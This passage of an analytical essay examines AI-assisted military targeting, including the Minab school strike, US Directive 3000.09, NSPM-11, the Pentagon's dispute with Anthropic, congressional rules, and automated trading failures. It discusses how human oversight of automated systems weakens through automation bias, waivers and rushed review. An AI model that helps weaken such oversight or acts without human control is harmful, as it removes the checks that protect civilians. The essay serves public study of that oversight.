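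Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many targets as possible. He said that operators have very little time to check whether the targets are legitimate, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. In July the US commander in the region, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets, but the war continued.

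Outsiders know little about how accurate the software was. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Human analysts were correct 84 per cent of the time. Newer models may do much better. But these figures measure whether software can recognise an object, such as a lorry, not whether the military may lawfully attack it. For example, software could correctly recognise a building but fail to identify it as a school.

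The US military may not always know where it used AI. When asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly used AI and killed civilians, the Department of War said it could not determine whether AI was used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. Without records of which strikes used AI, nobody can compare the error rates of strikes planned with and without it.

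### The strike on the school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a US war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

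The best-supported explanation is an outdated database entry. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a legitimate military target, as Just Security explains. A preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that the error came from outdated intelligence. Satellite pictures show that a wall had separated the school from the base for about ten years. According to a Washington Post report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the school also had an outdoor play area and, by early 2016, its own entrances.

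People had apparently noticed the problem. A headline in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* refers to a missed note that identified the site as a school. According to Sgourdou (2026) in HuffPost Greece, CNN reported in July that military personnel had ignored warnings about old entries in the database. If these reports are right, the military had the information it needed, but the people who approved the strike either did not receive it or did not act on it.

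The role of AI is much less certain. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Semafor's sources blamed humans, not AI. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. By late November the Pentagon had not released the results of its investigation.

These accounts are compatible. An analyst could have entered the wrong label years ago, Maven could have carried it into a recommendation, and an officer could have approved the strike. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared current satellite pictures with older ones. Ten minutes of review instead of one would have helped only if the officer had used the time to check a source other than the database.

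The same error can recur throughout a campaign. If one database entry in 1,000 were out of date in this way, about 13 of 13,000 strikes would hit the wrong site, even if every reviewer checked the entry carefully. Lewis told O'Connor that AI can speed up this type of error when it simply copies existing military tasks.

Software could also help prevent mistakes like the one at Minab. The Decoder reports that some experts want target entries automatically compared with public services such as Google Maps, with anomalies flagged for a person to review. Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This use of AI is promising because a computer can check thousands of entries that no analyst has time to reopen. It will find mistakes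 like the one at Minab only if it checks the entries against information from outside the original database.

### The hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI and human rights, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission is a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that investigates human rights but does not write laws. Feldstein testified, as did a researcher in applied ethics and representatives of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Institute for Innovative Governance.

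Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Most of the witnesses came from organisations that campaign on human rights or study the risks of new technology, so they were not a neutral sample of expert opinion. But their warning is consistent with the experiments on automation bias and with what investigators have found so far about Minab.

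The hearing also dealt with a gap in the public debate, which has focused on weapons that fire without a human decision. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for United Nations talks in June, describes how armed forces use AI to decide whom to target, how much force to use and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that AI companies' refusal to support fully autonomous weapons sets a low standard and diverts attention from the tools that select and rank targets. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered the strike on Minab if an officer approved it.

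### What the new US targeting doctrine changes

On 25 June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its doctrine for choosing and attacking targets. The military had approved the new text in April without announcing it and has not released it, so the public can read only the 2018 edition. The revised doctrine reportedly describes a future shift from actions that humans initiate to actions that AI initiates under human oversight.

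*Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an explanation of the report by the software company SoftwareSeni, says commanders have already stopped approving each engagement in advance. It says they now supervise the AI's recommendations, watch for civilians and can veto a strike, perhaps within seconds. That would move commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

The reported wording supports a weaker conclusion, because a doctrine can describe how its authors think warfare will change without permitting commanders to fight that way now. The Pentagon's separate directive on autonomous weapons already allows some systems to attack without approval of each strike, so the revision did not need to permit this. A Defense Department official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official did not say which decisions are critical, and a commander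 might consider the decision to strike a headquarters critical but not the decision to strike each vehicle in a convoy.

Until the Pentagon publishes the text, the shift is best understood as an official forecast. The forecast still matters because armed forces buy equipment and train officers years before they need them. If planners expect AI to initiate attacks, they may order systems that let people veto a strike but have no approval step. A later commander who wants to approve each strike may then be unable to do so with that software.

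### The military case for more delegation

Jamming gives armed forces one strong reason to delegate, since a weapon that needs constant permission is useless when the enemy can block the signal. Mass attacks are another reason. If a ship's crew needs ten seconds to review each incoming missile and 40 missiles arrive within a minute, the crew can review only six. If the ship may fire only with approval, the other 34 get through and could kill everyone on board.

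US opponents may not wait for human approval. Ross Coffman, a retired US lieutenant general, told Schogol of Task & Purpose that the militaries of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans, for instance with weapons that fire when a sensor detects movement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate in the spring that the United States had to stay ahead and that AI provided an advantage in "targeting cycles" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*).

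People also make deadly mistakes without AI. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack. A machine that acted only on the recorded altitude would not have made that error.

Michael Santoro, a professor at Santa Clara University, develops this argument in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. He imagines soldiers who have heard that an attacker may be using a white van. When they see one, they must judge whether it is the attacker's, based on its movements, the time of day and its distance from known threats. Santoro argues that if these clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, a model can learn them too. He adds that if the situation is so new that a model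 trained on a great deal of data cannot interpret it, a tired and frightened soldier is unlikely to do better.

Someone must also decide how many missed attackers are acceptable for each civilian harmed by mistake. Santoro thinks commanders should settle this in advance, when they can debate it and answer for it, rather than leave it to each soldier under fire. People would still watch the system for signs of general failure, such as a sudden change in the kinds of target it selects. He would only stop relying on an operator's last-minute veto as the main protection against error.

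### The reply

Much of this case applies to only some decisions. Jamming is a reason to let a drone finish an attack on a tank that a pilot has chosen, but not necessarily to let it choose the next tank. Missiles approaching a ship require a response within seconds, but the school at Minab had stood behind its wall for about ten years, and nobody has suggested that it posed an urgent threat.

Santoro's argument is strongest when the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses". An armed force can give reviewers recent pictures and other analysts' notes, and they may then know something the system does not, as the call workers in Pennsylvania did.

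Mistakes by software can also spread further than mistakes by soldiers. If 100 soldiers each misjudge vans in their own way, some errors will be isolated and others will cancel out. If one model controls 100 drones and has learned to treat a common kind of delivery van as hostile, all the drones will make the same error until somebody notices. Feldstein similarly warned O'Connor that a design flaw can easily cause outsized problems because software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommended targets. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), adds that an enemy can cause such errors deliberately by corrupting the data or deceiving the sensors.

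ARI also doubts that people on the loop can supervise these systems, because automation bias and short decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping. This is a problem for Santoro, who relies on people to notice when the system as a whole is failing. That would be easier than approving each shot, since a general failure can show up over hours, but some of the damage would already have happened by then.

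In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a friendly-fire incident during a long battle in Afghanistan in 2009. His snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement, and radio intercepts supported their reports. He gave permission to fire, and the shots wounded two Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision was his responsibility. Ramos thinks that AI that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have prevented the mistake, but he does not want AI to make the decision to fire.

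Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are few civilians and objects are easy to tell apart. In close combat, he argues, soldiers have to infer what a person intends, and AI cannot replace that judgment. That claim may prove wrong as models improve. But he prefers software that points out conflicting evidence to a human reviewer, which would be useful even if the software were more accurate than the reviewer on average. For a fixed target such as a building, planners usually have time to investigate conflicting evidence before anyone fires.

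## Military rules on human judgment and their revision

Ramos wants a soldier rather than software to decide when to fire in close combat. US military policy does not require this. The main rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by about 3 September. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version, though it may have finished one without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. The 2023 edition is still the latest public version and the baseline for judging any replacement.

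### Three kinds of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

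A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but the set of all tanks of a certain model does not. A missile fired at four tanks that an operator has seen crossing a bridge is therefore semi-autonomous, even if the missile selects which of the four to hit. A missile sent to search a valley for any tank of a certain model is autonomous.

These categories are a poor guide to how much control a person keeps during the attack. The Ukrainian drones that follow a marked target after losing their radio link would be semi-autonomous under the US definitions, because a pilot chose the target. They would fall in the category with the lighter rules, even though the pilot is out of the loop in the last seconds and nobody can call them back. The Phalanx gun in automatic mode is classed as autonomous, although its crew is on the loop and can switch it off.

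A weapon's category also depends on how the military intends to use it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that US forces field some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they can act autonomously. The directive forbids commanders to use such a weapon autonomously without the approval required for an autonomous weapon, but the weapon itself may have nothing to prevent such use.

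The directive excludes cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. A program such as Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire at them, could fall under the last exclusion. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, the Washington research institute where Bondar works, proposes closing this gap by treating the whole software-run kill chain as a weapon system. The directive also binds only the Pentagon, so it does not apply to the CIA, which Human Rights Watch (2023) noted has played an active part in armed drone operations.

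### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines about 20 terms but does not define "appropriate".

American officials have defended the rule's flexibility at the United Nations as deliberate, saying that the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. A ship's crew under attack by 40 missiles can decide when to switch on the automatic defences, but cannot consider each missile. A commander planning to strike a building may have days to decide. The rule also doesn't specify when a person must exercise judgment, so deciding where and for how long to activate a weapon can count.

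The directive is more exact about the weapon itself:

- It must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further input.
- Its controls must show trained operators which actions they have to take and which the system will take by itself. The Patriot crew that shot down a US Navy aircraft in 2003 had no such warning when they readied their launchers.
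- It must pass realistic tests against an enemy that adapts, and engineers must test later software changes as well.

The directive requires the military to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out its missions. It does not require the military to eliminate them, and it gives no figure for what is acceptable.

Suppose a commander sends 20 drones to search ten square kilometres for one hour and attack any tank of a certain model. The commander has chosen the place, time and type of target but never sees the tanks. The directive permits this if the drones have passed their reviews and tests and the commander obeys the law of war. Whether the commander exercised enough judgment would depend on facts the directive does not settle, such as how many civilians live in the area and how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank.

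### Senior review before development and before fielding

Before the military formally develops an autonomous weapon, three senior officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops can use it, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must approve it again.

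In the first review, the officials check that the weapon is designed to allow human judgment, stay within its intended time and area, and account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that it has a test plan and a preliminary legal review. In the second review, they check that the weapon has performed well in realistic tests, that its operators have adequate training, and that engineers have shown they can reprogram it quickly if it does something unintended.

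A prototype put into operational use counts as fielded, so it needs the second review even if the military service calls it an experiment. A modified weapon needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved.

The officials approve a type of weapon and a way of using it, and troops can then use it thousands of times without asking them again. This is human review at an earlier stage. The officials have test results, lawyers and time, which give them advantages over a tired operator with 20 seconds to decide, but they cannot know that a particular building has since become a school.

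Many weapons do not need senior review, as these examples show.

| Weapon | What selects the target | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked | The pilot | No |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode, with the crew watching, against a missile attack | The weapon | No |
| Automatic jammer used against enemy radios | The weapon | No |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks | The weapon | Yes |
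| Automatic gun that guards a base and fires at people | The weapon | Yes |

The ship's gun is exempt because a crew supervises it, it defends a manned vessel against a sudden or mass attack, and it fires only at objects. Supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles have a similar exemption. The jammer is exempt because it neither kills nor uses physical force. The gun that guards the base needs review, even with a crew supervising it, because its targets are people.

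The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The officials who may ask for a waiver are the same four who would carry out the two reviews. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the Pentagon to tell Congress or the public about it. The separate rules on human judgment and testing still apply under a waiver. Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic urged the Pentagon to limit the use of waivers and be open about its reviews.

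The 2023 revision was mostly meant to make this process easier to follow. Experts told Breaking Defense that the new flow chart and working group would help officials who wanted to develop autonomous weapons, and that the revision added no major new limits. If the experts are right, critics who want to preserve the 2023 text are defending a fairly permissive policy.

### Is a human always in the loop?

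The directive has no general requirement that a person approve each attack. While the Pentagon was preparing the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the Pentagon's policy, and the 2023 text does not use it either.

In June 2026 a defense official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human action, which contradicts the official's statement if being in the loop means approving each attack.

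The official may have meant more broadly that a person always decides to activate the weapon and answers for the result. The same statement placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the operator and the chain of command, not on the software. But a commander can be responsible for 20 drone attacks without having approved any of them individually.

In practice, US forces may approve every attack except defensive fire against missiles. If so, the protection comes from current practice, which commanders could abandon without any change to the directive.

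### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to require its suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) probably overstates the effect of that month's AI memo when it says the memo apparently removed the requirement for human judgment over autonomous weapons. In the summer, Liang still described the requirement as established policy, and the president would probably not have ordered an update to the directive in June if the memo had already replaced it.

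Anthropic supplied AI models to the Pentagon under terms that excluded their use for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of people in the United States. A term allowing "any lawful use" would have removed both limits. No US statute generally bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive Directive 3000.09, its policy on them. A limit in a supplier's contract would therefore still apply if the policy changed, unlike a promise to obey the law and current policy.

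The company refused the new terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, but accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. A Pentagon spokesman replied that the department had no wish to use AI for either of the excluded purposes. The disagreement was therefore more about who should decide on future military uses than about current ones.

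In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. Liang calls the Pentagon's actions against the company "unprecedented". Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

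The government then made its position general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed by the president on 5 June, requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year if national security requires it.

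A good argument for this policy is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they can't remove a software company's board. A supplier that could withdraw a system in the middle of an operation would also have power over soldiers' lives. Even people who agree with Anthropic's two limits may not want every supplier to set its own limits.

But the policy also removes a check. During the war with Iran, an Anthropic official said the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists. A supplier with the right to refuse could have withheld the model from that work until somebody tested it. Without that right, a supplier can only warn the military, whose own testers then have to catch the problem. The memorandum requires rigorous testing, but Liang reports that the administration's budget request would cut funding for the Pentagon's operational testing office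 by two-thirds.

### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's four aims, which are to speed up adoption, adapt commercial technology, make systems reliable and controllable, and keep commanders accountable.

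The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment", so it does not order the Pentagon to keep or drop the directive's central rule. The president does require "controllability", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Oversight by a person on the loop would meet that requirement, and so would oversight by someone who corrects the system only after a mistake.

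The administration argues that earlier governments slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy while competitors built autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to give troops the most advanced systems while ensuring responsible use and clear accountability. EPIC, a group that campaigns for privacy, accuses the government of paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

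NSPM-11 also cancelled a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and the guidance issued under it. That guidance had prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The cancellation removed one written prohibition, but it does not mean that the military has changed how it controls nuclear weapons.

The yearly review is a sensible response to fast-moving technology. Just over ten years passed between the directive's first two editions. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that new inventions can make a policy outdated within six months, and that the United States has to be able to respond to what its adversaries introduce. But yearly revisions can also loosen a policy gradually, because each change looks minor compared with the previous year's text. Comparing every new edition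 with the 2023 one as well would help.

Small changes in wording could greatly reduce senior review. The exemption for supervised defensive weapons covers only those used against "materiel" targets (equipment and other objects). Deleting that word would let the Pentagon field automatic guns that fire at people without senior review. The Pentagon could also keep every rule on human judgment but lower the rank of the officials who approve weapons, or require a new review only for larger changes to a weapon.

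Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of rewriting the directive quickly and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits human judgment. Senator Gallego's office (2026) listed some of his questions, which Hegseth was to answer by 26 June. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. He also asked whether the Pentagon had studied the risk that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident with an autonomous weapon so that allied countries would withdraw permission for US bases and flights.

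Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of the kill chain makes it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war. His letter instead appeals to the military's self-interest. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, expects that self-interest to keep unreliable weapons out of service anyway. He told NOTUS that his team had written the revision to adapt to new technology.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

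On 30 September Hegseth announced a new military command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine was that a force needs a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars. He wants the command to combine buying weapons with using them, so that troops, engineers and entrepreneurs can improve designs together.

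A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the team's orders of 30 November. The team must discuss the necessary powers with Congress by the end of December, the Pentagon must propose a commander to the president by 7 January 2027, and the command must begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

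The command's official mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. The mission does not cover who approves a strike, and many of the new systems may well be semi-autonomous or unarmed. The pace of the work is more likely to affect human review. A team that updates a drone's targeting software every two weeks makes 26 updates a year. If one in ten of those updates is a substantial change, the 2023 directive requires two or three new rounds of senior review a year for that drone alone, each with two approvals.

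With dozens of such drones, the three officials would face the same problem as the reviewers of code and insurance claims. They could hire more staff to prepare the reviews, delay the updates, approve them in bundles, or classify fewer changes as substantial. The last option would need no waiver or change to the directive.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress could make human judgment a legal requirement. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved such rules on 10 June as part of the annual defence bill. According to Liang, the rules largely follow a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The committee was not trying to stop autonomous weapons, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

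The Senate text would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and add that commanders and operators must have "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, pressed for the second phrase. NOTUS points out that the bill still does not specify what human judgment would involve in practice. The bill does give more detail on what a weapon must let people do.

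| | 2023 directive | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| **Supervision** | Only some exemptions depend on it | Systems must allow human supervision |
| **Stopping an attack** | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Means to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe for manual control |
| **Records** | Technology and data that staff can audit | Records of the data and logic behind target selection |
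| **Accidents** | Monitoring and data collection after testing | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| **Nuclear weapons** | No specific rule | No AI decision to launch or detonate |
| **Who can change it** | The Pentagon | Congress |

The records and the repository may be the most useful additions. The Pentagon could not determine whether AI had contributed to strikes in Iraq that killed civilians. If it had kept records of how software selected the targets, investigators could have found out. A repository of near misses would also help identify problems before anyone died, as airlines learn from reports of planes that nearly collided.

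The requirement to allow intervention is harder to apply. Nobody can intervene by radio once an enemy has jammed a drone's link. A rule requiring a working link until impact would therefore ban the terminal guidance that makes Ukrainian drones effective. If the rule instead accepted a fail-safe that aborts the attack when the target disappears from the camera, it would allow the drones, but no person would make the final decision.

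The nuclear prohibition covers the decision to launch but not the choice of targets. Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democratic senator from New York, had also proposed a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, but the committee left it out. A president who makes the launch decision personally could therefore still choose from options that software had prepared.

The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, is much less detailed. It tells the Pentagon to update its own policy and consider many of the same issues. Supporters can argue, as Rounds does, that technology changes faster than legislation. But the House version would give critics little help if the Pentagon weakened the directive, because the Pentagon would be following the law as long as it had considered the issues.

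Horowitz favours legislation that keeps people central to decisions about the use of force. The Center for American Progress argued for such rules in October in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the steps members of Congress were taking in the summer but found important gaps in civilian protection.

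*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate still had only its committee's text. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) describes the version that the House Armed Services Committee released on 8 December as final. However, Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day and still disagreed on some points.

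The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) begins with parts on procurement and research, which include standards for autonomous weapons that defend against small drones, and requirements for autonomy in unmanned ships. No section heading in those parts refers to human judgment, so the Senate's rules will remain a separate section only if negotiators put them in a later part of the bill. The rules would then bind the Pentagon only once both chambers had passed the bill and the president had signed it.

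### Britain, NATO and China

Like American policy, the UK's 2022 policy on military AI is vague. It requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and the Ministry of Defence accepts that a person may supervise the weapon in real time or set its limits in advance. The ministry also stated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, a commitment that the United States has not made.

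NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for appropriate judgment and care, clear human responsibility, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon had adopted very similar principles in 2020, and the 2023 directive repeats them. NATO leaves its members to apply the principles through their own rules and does not require a person to approve each strike.

China has supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, but its 2022 paper for UN talks described the unacceptable weapons very narrowly. Among other features, they operate without human control throughout the operation and cannot be stopped once started. A drone with an off-switch that nobody has time to use might fall outside such a ban. China could therefore support the ban and still build many weapons that the Pentagon would call autonomous.

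### The UN talks and meaningful human control

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any one government can block an agreement. They met in March 2026, days after the height of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and Human Rights Watch urged them to oppose the American decision. Their expert group was due to report to a conference of the treaty's members in November.

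Most governments want to go further than the Geneva talks have. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, with three against and 15 abstaining. The United States supported that resolution but, like Russia, opposed another in late 2025. General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and no treaty dedicated to autonomous weapons is in force.

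Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons want it to require "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The phrase has no agreed definition, but most versions require that the people using a weapon understand how it will behave, know the circumstances of the attack, limit where and how long the weapon operates, and be able to intervene if those circumstances change. The International Committee of the Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable for such control or that target people, and restrict the rest.

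American officials have argued that the military should judge a weapon by whether it does what its commander intended, rather than by how much control people have over it. A pilot cannot control a homing missile after launch, but it may hit the intended target far more reliably than an unguided bomb. The crew of the *Vincennes* had full control of their missiles and still shot down an airliner. On this view, a rule that demands more human control could sometimes kill more civilians.

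Advocates of human control can accept the point about accuracy and still reject the conclusion. With a homing missile, a person has already chosen the particular target. A weapon that searches for its own targets makes some of those choices itself, and its commander's intention may not cover what it finds. If the commander meant to destroy the enemy's tanks and one has stopped beside a crowded clinic, somebody has to decide whether the attack is still justified.

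The two sides are closer on some weapons than their slogans suggest. For the 20 drones hunting tanks, advocates of meaningful human control would ask whether civilians live in the area, whether an hour is short enough for conditions to stay the same, and whether the commander can recall the drones. Officials reviewing the weapon under Directive 3000.09 should ask much the same questions. If the drones searched an empty desert and the commander could call off the attack, many advocates might accept their use. But if the drones hunted soldiers instead of tanks, the Red Cross would want them prohibited, while the directive would allow them after two senior reviews, or without those reviews if the deputy secretary waived them.

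## How lost review can lead to large-scale harm

A commander who sends out 20 drones without seeing their targets may make a mistake that kills a few people. Losing human review leads to a catastrophe only if something multiplies such mistakes or prevents people from correcting them. An error may repeat faster than anyone can stop it, automated systems may provoke one another, or copies of the same model may all fail at once. People may also gradually come to depend on automation so heavily that they can no longer take back control of decisions. There are already examples of the fast failures in stock markets, but the gradual loss of control is mostly a forecast.

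### One error repeated for 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US shares, made a mistake that cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, traced the loss to a routine software update (*Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, 2013).

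Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. A technician installed new code on seven servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, its engineers had also moved the code that signalled to the old function that an order was complete. When the market opened, the switch turned on the old function on the eighth server, which kept trading after it had filled the customers' orders.

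The server turned those 212 orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight had people on the loop, and senior staff saw a large position building in one account when the market opened. But their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Nothing stopped the trading when the account exceeded its $2 million limit. At an even pace, the unwanted positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit could have stopped the server almost at once. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails that identified the fault before the market opened, but the company had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

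While looking for the cause, the engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began to run the old function too.

The harm from a repeated error depends on how fast it repeats and how long it takes someone to stop it. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. If its software had traded ten times as fast, staff would have had to stop it within four and a half minutes to keep the loss the same. Unlike the 4 million trades, the eight servers were few enough for one person to review. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event, but Knight had no rule requiring one.

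Knight survived until a merger the following year. It paid $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013). Other investors got better or worse prices than they should have, but Knight bore most of the cost, and all of the damage could be repaired with money. An agent that changed drug doses in thousands of hospitals at the same speed could do irreversible harm before anyone opened the monitoring screen.

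### The flash crash

The US stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 did not require a faulty program. An investor wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor left the sale to an algorithm that set its selling rate at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

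High-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, bought many of these contracts and resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200, according to the official report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

Trading between other programs could make the algorithm sell faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would aim to sell 900 in the next. If other programs passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 30,000, it would aim to sell 2,700, even if no new long-term buyer had appeared. The Dow Jones index fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of that within another twenty, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

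In *Crash Cart*, a statement issued as a commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit" for the 2010 flash crash. Investors were already nervous about Europe's economy, and buyers were scarce. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the exchange's trading records, found that high-frequency traders had not caused the fall and had traded much as they did on the previous three days. Testing automated systems one at a time is not enough to make them safe, because programs that behave normally can still produce a crash together.

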